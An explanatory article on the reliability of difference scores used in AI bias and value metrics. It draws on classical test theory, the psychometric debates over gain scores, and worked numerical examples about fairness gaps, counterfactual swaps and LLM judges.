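# Reliability of difference scores in measuring AI bias and values

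## Where AI bias and value metrics subtract one score from another

A difference score is one measured score minus another. Psychologists use difference scores to measure how much a pupil gained over a school year, or how much slower a person reacts in one condition than in another, and they have argued since the 1950s about when to trust them. Many measures of bias and values in AI systems are also difference scores. A researcher scores a language model on material about one group and on matching material about another, then treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of bias. Both scores contain some noise, and subtracting one from the other rarely removes all of it.

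### Scores, errors and reliability

Classical test theory, psychology's traditional account of test scores, splits each observed score in two:

observed score = true score + measurement error

The true score is the average a measurement would give over all the repetitions one counts as equivalent, so someone has to decide whether a new set of questions or a new wording counts as the same measurement. Measurement error is the observed score on one occasion minus the true score. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat AI models as the test-takers, so an occasion can be a run, a prompt template or an annotator.

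Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between the things measured. It runs from 0 to 1. In an example from Truong and Koyejo, models' accuracy on a benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or a variance of 25, and the reliability is 0.90. True differences then account for 22.5 of the 25, and error accounts for the other 2.5. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in one model's score, is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6 points. A 95% interval around that score extends about 3.2 points either way.

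The reliability of 0.90 applies to the benchmark only when it is used with those particular models. On a more closely matched set of models, the observed scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and so a variance of 4. Error would still contribute 2.5 of that variance, so reliability would drop to about 0.38, even though each score is as precise as before. A reliability figure therefore means little unless it comes with the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as models, languages, stereotypes or people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a convention from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and treats anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

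### Metrics with a subtraction inside

The plainest case is the group fairness gap:

gap = score for group A − score for group B

The score can be accuracy, an error rate, or a selection rate (the share of a group's applicants that the system picks). With more than two groups, developers need a rule for which pair to subtract. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommended one to teams working on mathematics learning in low-income middle schools. Their AUC Gap is the highest subgroup AUC minus the lowest, so it is never negative. AUC measures predictive performance and equals 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

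A fairness gap usually compares different people or different questions. In a counterfactual swap the researcher changes only a group marker in a prompt, such as a name or pronoun, and records how the output changes:

gap = average over prompts of (score with marker A − score with marker B)

In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two candidates for a job, university place or loan, then choose again with the gender labels on the profiles swapped. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI varies the user's name, such as "Brian" or "Ashley", across more than 600 prompts. An older model, GPT-4o, grades the replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI picked prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten before publishing it. This shrinks the gap and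 its standard error by the same factor, so the published number has the same relative uncertainty as the raw one.

The marker can also be a whole dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in Standard American English and one in African-American Vernacular English. Models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and the researchers subtracted the African-American Vernacular English rating from the Standard American English one. They then divided the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get an effect size, Cohen's d. Noise in the ratings increases that standard deviation, so if two models have the same mean difference, the one with noisier ratings gets a smaller d.

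Some tests compare a stereotyped sentence with a counter-stereotyped one:

gap = log-probability of the stereotyped sentence − log-probability of the counter-stereotyped sentence

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes several tests of this kind. CrowS-Pairs uses paired sentences, such as ones about a discovery "you wouldn't expect" from a female or a male astrophysicist. If the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, the pair counts as evidence of bias. WinoBias compares performance instead of probability. The model has to work out whether "him" or "her" refers to, for example, the secretary or the physician, and the researcher compares its results on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

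Developers who try to remove a bias measure it twice and report the debiasing gain:

gain = gap before debiasing − gap after debiasing

Each of these gaps is the difference between two scores, so the gain is calculated from four. Kondapally and colleagues made this comparison after fine-tuning models to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same rating.

Research on values has its own version, which sets what a model professes against what it does:

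gap = stated value − observed choice

If a model endorses honesty over politeness in 90% of questionnaire items but picks the honest option in 70% of practical scenarios, the gap is 20 points. The two scores come from different instruments, with different items and answer formats, so researchers have to put them on a common scale before the difference means anything. Errors caused by a quirk of the questionnaire will not cancel out in the subtraction, because the scenarios do not share that quirk.

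### Comparing two models

Whichever metric one uses, asking which of two models is more biased means taking a difference of differences:

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

When one score is subtracted from another, the variances of their independent errors add. If each of the four scores has the standard error of 1.6 points from the benchmark example, each model's gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 3.2. A real difference of 3 points between the gaps would be about as large as the typical error.

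Asking both sides the same questions makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because a hard question lowers both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 6 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, 4 if they compare the models problem by problem, and 1 to 2 if they also average over repeated answers. Pairing therefore helps counterfactual swaps, where both halves share a prompt, more than fairness gaps, where each group often has its own questions.

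Published comparisons often omit the margin of error. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports scores on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One item describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version the right answer is "unknown"; the other version supplies the missing fact. The bias score is positive when errors tend to match stereotypes and negative when they tend to contradict them. With the fact supplied, Sonnet 5 scored 1.93% and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, scored −0.67%, a difference of differences of 2.6 points. Anthropic calls all the results close to zero and attributes the change of sign to Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" slightly more often when the truth contradicts a stereotype. That explanation may well be right, but the table marks the best and second-best models with a note that the marking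 ignores the margin of error, and it gives no standard errors from which to calculate one.

### Where the error comes from

A score depends on which items were chosen for the test, and another equally good set would have given a different score. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one sample of 100 questions to the next, so the lead of 2 means little. This error disappears if only those 100 questions matter. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy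 are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who publish a bias gap rarely care only about the sentences in the test, so the wider interval is usually the relevant one.

Researchers can use the same items but word the instruction differently. For example, they can present CrowS-Pairs sentences with the instruction "Which sentence better reflects reality?" or "Which of the provided options is more realistic?" In principle, the model should give the same answers to both. But Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that bias scores vary with the instruction, and they suggest treating the prompts as parallel forms of one test, whose agreement researchers should check.

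Language models also sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to variation within one model, and warns that evaluators who take a single sample may mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt or the model. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise. Two tests with the same average score can differ a good deal in how noisy they are. NIST found that models scored about 83% on both a task about simple tables and a task about logical fallacies, but answered individual table questions more consistently.

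The training seed sets a model's random starting point and the order in which it sees its training data. Two models trained the same way but with different seeds can show different gaps. This variation is error for a researcher who claims that a training method produces biased models, but not for a company deciding whether to release one finished model, because that model's seed is already fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that disagreement between seeds could mean either that the measure is unreliable or that the models really learned different biases.

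The last source of error is the judge, often another language model, that scores free-text answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge on unchanged prompts and responses. The total moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the verdicts on individual prompts changed. Errors that cancel over a whole benchmark are less likely to cancel in a gap computed from a few dozen prompts. Replacing the judge changes scores more than rerunning it does. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied 2–4 times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one judge.

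Some of that disagreement does not affect the gap between two scores. On one *MÖVE* metric, one judge gave an average of 0.898 and another gave 0.823. If the stricter judge lowers both groups' scores by the same amount, subtraction cancels the effect. But a judge that is stricter on one group's answers, or on one model's, changes the gap. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), two judges produced nearly the same gap between one pair of models but ranked another pair in opposite orders. Repeating a measurement with one such judge will not expose the problem. Truong and Koyejo note that a judge with a constant bias can be highly reliable, because a bias that recurs every time becomes part of the true score.

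### Three questions about a gap

Researchers can ask how precise one model's gap is, whether the average gap differs from zero, and whether the gaps put models in the right order. People tend to take a good answer to one of these questions as a good answer to all three.

Some invented numbers show how far they can come apart. Suppose every model in a population favours group A, with true gaps that average 5 points and have a standard deviation of only half a point. Each measured gap has a standard error of 2 points. Five such models, measured twice, might look like this:

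| Model | True gap | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| D | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| E | 5.6 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The average gap is 5.1 points in both runs, with a standard error of about 0.8, so there is no serious doubt that it is real. A single model's gap is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. The ranking of models is almost useless. Model A has the smallest true gap but ranks as the most biased in the first run, and model E moves from fourth place to first between runs. Across the population of models, true differences contribute a variance of 0.25 and error contributes 4, so the reliability is about 0.06. If the true gaps and the errors are normally distributed, the metric will put a random pair of models in the right order about 58% of the time, compared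 with 50% by chance.

Conversely, gaps can average zero and still order the models very well, as when five models have true gaps of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 points, each measured with a standard error of 1.

Which errors matter also depends on the question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, separates relative error, which changes the rank order, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all scores up or down together. If a clumsy wording adds 3 points to every model's gap, the ranking stays the same, but each gap is wrong by 3 points. The average gap may then look reliably different from zero when it is not, and adding more models does not fix this.

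In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence about the direction of bias. They asked ten models how far they agreed with a claim favouring one side, such as remote work over office work, and with its mirror image, then reversed the sign of the mirrored answers and averaged. On each of the six workplace topics, all ten models leaned the same way. The tests of whether each mean differs from zero should be read with caution, because they count the 720 responses for each model and topic as separate observations, although the prompts are rewordings and translations of one claim and its mirror image. Agreement among ten models on all six topics is still unlikely to be due to chance, but an employer could not use it to tell which model leans least.

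## When a difference is less reliable than its parts

Subtracting one reliable score from another can produce an unreliable difference. Psychology textbooks have printed the formula that shows this since at least 1950, and many of their authors concluded that researchers should avoid difference scores. Researchers accept the algebra but have disagreed about which numbers to put into the formula, and later about whether reliability is the right thing to worry about.

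### The classical formula

Suppose a researcher scores a population of models on two tests, X and Y, which might be accuracy on questions about group A and accuracy on questions about group B. Each observed score is a true score plus an error, so the gap splits in the same way:

X − Y = (true X − true Y) + (error in X − error in Y)

The reliability of a difference score is the variance of the true difference divided by the variance of the observed difference. Calculating it requires the standard deviations of the two observed scores across models (σx and σy), their reliabilities (ρxx and ρyy) and the correlation between the scores (ρxy).

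The variance of any difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. For the observed gap this comes to

σx² + σy² − 2ρxyσxσy

The true gap follows the same rule. By the definition of reliability, true X has a variance of σx²ρxx and true Y has a variance of σy²ρyy. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so the true scores have the same covariance as the observed ones. The variance of the true gap is then

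σx²ρxx + σy²ρyy − 2ρxyσxσy

Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the classical formula:

reliability of X − Y = (σx²ρxx + σy²ρyy − 2ρxyσxσy) / (σx² + σy² − 2ρxyσxσy)

When the two scores have equal standard deviations, these cancel, and a simpler version remains:

reliability of X − Y = ((ρxx + ρyy)/2 − ρxy) / (1 − ρxy)

Take two scores that each have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.80, so that 80 of the 100 is true variance and 20 is error. If they correlate at 0.70, their covariance is 70. The true gap has a variance of 80 + 80 − 140, or 20. The two error variances add up to 40. True differences therefore account for 20 of the 60 points of variance in the observed gap, and the reliability is 0.33. Other correlations give very different answers:

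| Correlation between the two scores | True variance of the gap | Error variance of the gap | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| −0.50 | 260 | 40 | 0.87 |

Subtracting one score from the other removes the true variance they share but keeps the error from both. The error variance of the gap is 40 in every row, so each model's gap has a standard error of about 6.3 points at any correlation. As the correlation rises, the true gaps differ less from one model to the next. At an observed correlation of 0.80, the two true scores rise and fall by the same amount across models, so every model has the same true gap and all the variation in the observed gaps is noise.

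Accuracy scores for two groups usually correlate positively, because a model that answers questions about one group well tends to do the same for the other. This correlation makes the gap between the scores less reliable than the scores themselves, even when the tests are very good. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.97 but correlate at 0.95, the gap between them has a reliability of 0.40. A negative correlation makes the gap more reliable than either score, as in the last row, but this would require models that do well for one group to tend to do badly for the other.

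### The dispute over using differences

Lord (1958), in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, calculated how often judgments about individual students would be correct at each level of reliability, and concluded that a difference may be quite useful even when its reliability is very low by conventional standards.

If true gaps and errors are both normally distributed and the average gap is zero, the sign of an observed gap correctly shows which group a model favours about 70% of the time at a reliability of 0.33, 78% at 0.60 and 85% at 0.80. Large gaps are safer to judge. Even at a reliability of 0.33, the sign is right about 92% of the time when the observed gap is two standard deviations from zero. Being right 70% of the time might be good enough for choosing which models to audit first, but not for announcing that a named model is biased against women.

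Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, were much more critical of difference scores, and unreliability was only one of their reasons. They also objected that a raw gain is systematically related to the error in the scores used to calculate it. A pupil who has bad luck on the first test gets a low score and then, on average, a large gain. Something similar happens if a developer picks the models with the largest measured gaps, debiases them and measures again. Part of the improvement appears because chance error inflated the first measurements.

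They also thought that most researchers who calculate gains could answer their questions better with another method. To compare two teaching methods in a randomised experiment, they recommended comparing the final scores, adjusted for the earlier ones. To find out which kinds of people learn fastest, they recommended predicting the final score from the starting score and other attributes. For picking out unusual individuals, they suggested looking for people who did much better or worse than others with a similar starting score. All three methods use some form of regression instead of subtraction.

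Researchers also use differences to define concepts, and most bias metrics are defined this way. Cronbach and Furby's example was self-satisfaction, which some psychologists define as the difference between how people rate themselves and how they rate their ideal self. They saw no reason to assume that the second rating should count as much as the first. Its weight might be 0.6 or 1.3 and can only be determined from data, so they preferred to keep the two ratings separate in the analysis. A weight of one is easier to justify for a fairness gap, because equal treatment of two groups is often what the researcher wants to check, than for a gap between stated values and observed choices, where the two scores come from different instruments.

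Cronbach and Furby criticized gains calculated for individuals, which in AI means gaps calculated for individual models. But for testing whether a treatment changed a group's scores, they called the difference between the two sample means the best available estimate of the average true change.

The defence of difference scores grew stronger in the 1980s. Rogosa and Willett (1983) used an algebraic argument and a worked example to dispute what the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Their reliability depends heavily on what one assumes about the true scores, and *Critique of Difference Scores*, part of an online statistics text, works through two cases. If each person's true score stays the same between occasions, the difference contains only error and its reliability is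 zero. If people's true scores change by different amounts, those changes add true variance and the difference can be reliable.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, complained that hardly anyone had used data to estimate the reliability of gain scores. Textbook authors had instead printed tables calculated from the equal-variance formula. Williams and Zimmerman objected that such tables assume equal standard deviations, hold the observed correlation fixed and treat the errors as independent. They argued that algebra alone cannot rule out reliable difference scores, but did not claim that difference scores are usually reliable.

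### Testing the assumptions

When two scores are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if their standard deviations are equal. In the example with reliabilities of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70, changing the standard deviations from 10 and 10 to 10 and 2 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.33 to 0.73. Williams and Zimmerman give a more extreme case, in which the first score has a reliability of only 0.50 and the second has a reliability of 0.90. The first score's standard deviation is a tenth of the second's, and the difference has a reliability of 0.89.

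When one score varies much more than the other, the difference can be reliable, but it is nearly a copy of that score. With standard deviations of 10 and 2, the difference correlates at 0.99 with the more variable score. Humphreys, a critic of gain scores, stressed that they depend linearly on their components, and Williams and Zimmerman agreed in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* that he was right to stress this. A measure of AI bias could have this problem if every model is near the ceiling on questions about group A while accuracy on group B varies widely. The gap would then rank models reliably, but in nearly the same order as accuracy on group B alone, so reporting that accuracy would be clearer. The ranking might reflect general ability more than bias, a confusion that van der Wal and colleagues warn about.

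How often standard deviations differ depends on the kind of score. Williams and Zimmerman were thinking of teaching experiments, where most people know little at the start and their scores spread out as some learn more than others. They quote the measurement specialists Feldt and Brennan, who thought equal standard deviations were more realistic for a profile of different abilities than for measurements of growth. Most bias gaps are more like a profile. The two halves of a counterfactual swap use the same prompts and scale, so their standard deviations should be similar and the pessimistic formula should be roughly right. A debiasing gain is more like teaching, because a method that works well on some models and badly on others will change the spread of their scores.

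Researchers can also make the standard deviations equal by accident when they convert both scores to standard scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Williams and Zimmerman point out that this conversion can lower the reliability of the difference. Researchers may be tempted to use it when they want to subtract answers to practical scenarios from answers to a questionnaire.

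The objection about the observed correlation is more subtle. Textbook tables show what happens to the difference when the two tests become more reliable while the correlation between them stays put. But better tests also correlate more strongly, because less noise obscures the relationship between the true scores. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of ρxx × ρyy. For two scores with equal standard deviations and the same reliability r, and a true correlation of τ, the formula becomes

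reliability of X − Y = r(1 − τ) / (1 − rτ)

In the running example, the true correlation is 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875. Suppose the researcher adds enough questions to raise both reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.90. The observed correlation would then rise from 0.70 to 0.79, and the reliability of the gap would rise from 0.33 to 0.53. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.70, the reliability of the gap would reach 0.67.

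Williams and Zimmerman present this correction as favorable to difference scores. In one of their examples, the true correlation is 0.20, and raising both scores' reliabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70. For any one set of data, though, the two versions of the formula give the same answer, because the observed correlation already reflects both the true correlation and the noise. The corrected version is better for forecasting how reliable the difference would be on a longer test, and the forecast is often discouraging. If the true correlation is 0.90, each score needs a reliability of about 0.96 before the difference reaches 0.70. The true correlation could easily be that high if models' accuracy on both groups mostly reflects one general ability.

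### When the errors are correlated

The classical formula also requires the error in one score to be independent of the error in the other. That is hard to believe when both scores come from the same prompts. Some prompts may confuse a particular model whichever name they contain, so that it loses points on both sides for a reason unconnected with its true scores. (A prompt that is equally hard for every model lowers all their scores together and does not affect the ranking.)

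Suppose the true scores are the same as before, but the errors correlate at 0.50. Each error still has a variance of 20, so their covariance is 10. The error variance of the gap is 20 + 20 − 2 × 10, or 20, half its earlier value. The true gap still has a variance of 20, so the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

The shared errors also raise the observed correlation between the two scores from 0.70 to 0.80. A researcher who puts 0.80 into the classical formula gets a reliability of zero for a gap whose real reliability is 0.50. If the errors were more strongly correlated, the formula would give a negative reliability, which is impossible because reliability is a share of variance.

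Cronbach and Furby had already dealt with this in 1970, building on work by Stanley. They called two scores "linked" if they come from the same sitting or the same observer, and independent otherwise. The numerator of the formula should use the correlation between independent scores, because only true scores should contribute to it. The denominator should use the correlation between the scores the researcher subtracts. With 0.70 in the numerator and 0.80 in the denominator, the formula gives 20/40, which is the correct 0.50. So critics of gain scores, like defenders, knew that shared errors can make a difference more reliable.

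When both scores come from the same test, researchers can avoid the problem by working with individual items. They calculate a difference for each item and then estimate how consistently those differences tell people apart. In simulations, *Estimating Difference-Score Reliability in Pretest–Posttest Settings* found that the item-level method was less biased and more precise than the traditional formula. The method suits counterfactual swaps well because each pair of prompts already yields its own difference. A developer could split the pairs into two halves and check whether both halves rank the models in the same order.

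The pairs do have to differ from each other. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a bias measure made up of copies of one item would have perfect internal consistency. A thousand pairs built from one sentence template, with different names filled in, are close to being copies of one item. The two halves of such a set may agree very well and still predict poorly how the models behave with other sentences.

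Shared conditions can also make a difference noisier. Cronbach and Furby mention tests that measure reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, where someone who happens to read faster may understand less. An error that raises one score then tends to lower the other. The same happens when an AI judge divides ten points between two answers, because any point given to one answer by mistake is taken from the other. If the errors in the running example correlated at −0.50, the error variance of the gap would be 60 and its reliability would fall to 0.25.

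### Reliability is not precision

Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change. In her example, as Williams and Zimmerman describe it in their reply, everyone gains exactly the same amount. An instrument could record those gains very precisely and still have no reliability in the psychologist's sense, because there are no true differences between the people for it to detect.

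Williams and Zimmerman pointed out, as a correction, that when true differences do not vary, their reliability is zero if there is any measurement error and undefined (zero divided by zero) if there is none. They also extended the argument to single tests. If six people all have a true score of 100 and are measured with errors no larger than a ten-billionth of a point, the scores are precise but their reliability is zero. Low reliability despite precise scores can therefore occur without subtraction, but subtraction makes it more common, because differences vary less than the scores behind them when those scores share most of their true variance.

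Some of the confusion comes from the word "reliability". Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain that in engineering it often means how consistently an instrument measures a physical quantity, while in psychology it usually means how consistently scores distinguish people. They add that some specialists find the standard error more informative for practical purposes. *A Note on Simple Gain Score Precision* (1999) distinguishes two kinds of precision. Reliability depends on the population, and low reliability is a reason not to correlate gains with other variables. "Information", a measure from more recent test theory, depends on the individual examinee. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo showed in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, also differs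 from reliability because it depends on the absolute size of the true and error variances and not on their ratio.

Collins's objection is decisive for estimating the size of one model's gap, because only the standard error matters there. It is irrelevant to ranking models by their gaps, because if all the models have the same true gap, the ranking is worthless however precise the instrument is, and reliability should be zero.

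### Which models make up the population

Psychologists can usually name the population behind a reliability figure, such as the ninth-grade pupils at one school. Cronbach and Furby insist that every number in the formula come from the same population, and that researchers who borrow a published reliability coefficient adjust it for the variance of their own sample. With AI models, the population is less obvious. It could be every model on the market, the latest releases from the largest companies, or twenty fine-tuned versions of one base model.

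A gap, like a benchmark score, is less reliable when the models are more alike. A gap with an error variance of 5 has a reliability of 0.83 across a broad collection of models whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. Its reliability is only 0.17 among fine-tuned versions of one base model, whose true gaps might have a standard deviation of 1 point.

A single unusual model can also produce a high reliability. If a group contains nine of those similar models and an old one whose true gap is 15 points larger than their average, the reliability across all ten is about 0.81, because the test easily separates the old model from the rest. The order of the other nine is as uncertain as before.

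It is also not always clear what should stand in for the human test-taker. One researcher might choose a fine-tuned model, and another might choose the pre-trained model behind it. Van der Wal and colleagues call this choice a "translation step" from psychology to AI, and they ask researchers to state it openly because a reader cannot interpret the reliability without knowing it.

Testing hundreds of language models is much harder than testing hundreds of people, so reliability estimates for models are more uncertain. If two versions of a test correlate at 0.70 across 200 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.76. Across ten models, it runs from about 0.13 to 0.92, or from very poor to excellent reliability. This interval also assumes that the ten models are independent, but models from the same company often share training data and methods.

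*Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2026) examines gains between two tests among pupils who belonged to groups within sites. When the aim was to tell sites apart, leaving the groups or the individuals out of the analysis made the error look too small and the reliability too high. Someone who ranks AI companies by the average gap of their models would make the same mistake by ignoring how much each company's models differ.

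### Whether the metric or the model is unreliable

A bathroom scale that gives a different weight each morning might be faulty, or the person's weight might be changing. Bias measures have a severe form of this problem. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that a language model is itself a kind of measuring instrument, which captures statistical regularities in how people use language, some of them badly. If a word is rare in the training text, the model's representation of it is unreliable, and a bias score that uses the word will be unstable even if the metric is well designed.

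Evidence is mixed on whether bias scores stay consistent when a model is retrained with a different random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues cite research that found highly consistent gender bias scores for static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They also cite two studies that found low consistency for BERT, a language model from 2018.

Scoring every retrained model on two separate halves of the test helps distinguish real differences between seeds from noise in the metric. If the same seeds score as most biased on both halves, the models probably differ. If different seeds do, the metric is too noisy to show whether the models differ. The check works best when the halves also differ in wording and format, since a quirk common to both could produce matching rankings that don't reflect bias.

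Van der Wal and colleagues suggest a check that takes fewer resources, scoring one model repeatedly near the end of its training. The model's parameters should hardly change in the last 1% of training, so large jumps in the bias score during that period suggest measurement error. If two finished models' scores differ by less than either model's score varied over its last few checkpoints, the difference deserves little weight.

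### Classical test theory and AI judges

Researchers have started to apply the same statistics to language models that grade other models' answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics can easily describe the answers while appearing to describe the judge. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, marked short answers to science questions against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct mark for every point was known. On the 180 answers with usable marks, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the points.

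Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a standard measure of reliability that indicates how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks, which contain no error. A KR-20 of 0.52 therefore does not show that the judge marked poorly, because a perfect judge would get almost the same value.

The near-tie is partly luck. When Zhu scattered errors at random through the correct marks, at the judge's own error rates, the coefficient averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors came in clusters, which made its marks look more consistent and pushed the coefficient back up. In a simulation where Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, the coefficient rose from 0.01 for answers of similar quality to 0.68 for answers of widely varying quality. It was also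 about the same for a judge with 10% errors (0.451) as for one with 20% errors and more varied answers (0.457).

Near-identical answers cause the same problem as near-identical models, which undermines fixed reliability thresholds such as the conventional 0.7. Zhu criticises a paper by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge, since the figure also depends on how varied the graded samples are. The study used only one judge and artificial answers, so its error rates may not hold elsewhere, but the main argument does not depend on those rates. One judge with one prompt provides no variation between judges, so no calculation on its marks alone can separate the judge's share of the error from the rest.

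Zhu recommends publishing any such coefficient next to the value computed from correct marks, and reporting how often the judge errs in each direction. The direction matters for bias gaps. This judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of the points that it contained. A judge with those error rates, even if it treats two groups alike, gives more undeserved credit to the group whose answers contain fewer of the points, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 9. A reliability coefficient would not reveal this, because shrinking every gap in the same proportion does not change the models' order.

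## Experiments on people with large average effects and unreliable individual scores

The difference between two scores can show a clear average effect across a group and still be nearly useless for telling individuals apart. Psychologists showed this algebraically in the 1970s. They later found the same problem in some of their best-known laboratory tasks, including a test of implicit bias that AI researchers have since imitated.

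### Why a test can have the most power when reliability is zero

In the early 1970s many psychologists believed that nobody should use difference scores for anything. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, objected that the unreliability of differences is not a problem for an experimenter testing whether a treatment works. A significance test on the differences has the most power when their reliability is zero.

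Suppose 40 pupils gain an average of 3 points after a course. A t-test divides this average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the observed gains divided by the square root of 40. The observed gains vary partly because some pupils really learned more than others and partly because each gain contains error. If the error variance stays at 40 and only the true variance changes, the results are:

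| True variance of the gains | Reliability of the gains | Standard deviation of observed gains | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 7.7 | 67% |
| 60 | 0.60 | 10.0 | 46% |
| 160 | 0.80 | 14.1 | 26% |

In the top row, every pupil's true gain is 3 points, so there are no true differences to rank, and measurement error is the only source of uncertainty in the average. In the bottom row, the measured gains separate fast learners from slow ones quite well, but the average depends heavily on which 40 pupils are in the sample.

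Here, power falls as reliability rises because the error variance is fixed. If the experimenter reduces the error variance instead, both increase. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, simulated two ways of raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. Power increased when they cut the error variance and decreased when they increased the true variance. They also constructed two tests with the same power but reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904. Both had an observed variance of 8.2, which was nearly all error in the first test and nearly all true variance in the second.

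Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, accepted the result but called it "statistical legerdemain" and gave three reasons not to make too much of it. The first was that power does depend on the reliability of the two scores that go into the difference. In *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, Overall replied that he and Woodward had said so in 1975. Reliability matters here because noisy scores correlate weakly with each other, and subtracting a starting score only helps if it correlates well with the final one. If the two scores have equal standard deviations, the difference varies less than the final score alone only when their correlation is above 0.5.

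Humphreys and Drasgow also showed that one can define the reliability of a difference so that power does depend on it. But Overall objected that their definition counts treatment effects as true variance, so the reliability of the same test would change with every new treatment. The objection seems right, since such a reliability would no longer describe how well the test measures people.

Their most serious objection was that the statistical model behind the result rarely fits psychological data. It is hard to believe that a treatment affects everyone equally, as zero reliability requires. But Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, had already pointed out that zero is only the extreme case of a continuous relationship, as the other rows of the table show. Humphreys (1993), in *Further comments on reliability and power of significance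 tests*, later complained that statisticians vary each quantity independently, while researchers are much less free to do so. That is a fair point about planning experiments, but it doesn't change the algebra.

By the end, the two sides differed mainly in emphasis. Humphreys and Drasgow wrote in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* that a powerful test on differences requires reliable measurement of the original scores, which Overall had never denied. The low reliability of a difference score is therefore no reason to doubt its average, though a significant average isn't evidence that the score can rank individuals.

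### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, looked for this pattern in tasks that experimenters consider very dependable. In the Stroop task, people report the colour of a printed word and respond more slowly when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. One project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories found the Stroop effect every time. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points and respond more slowly when the symbols next to it point the other way. In both tasks, each person's score is their average response time on the conflicting trials minus their average on the matching ones.

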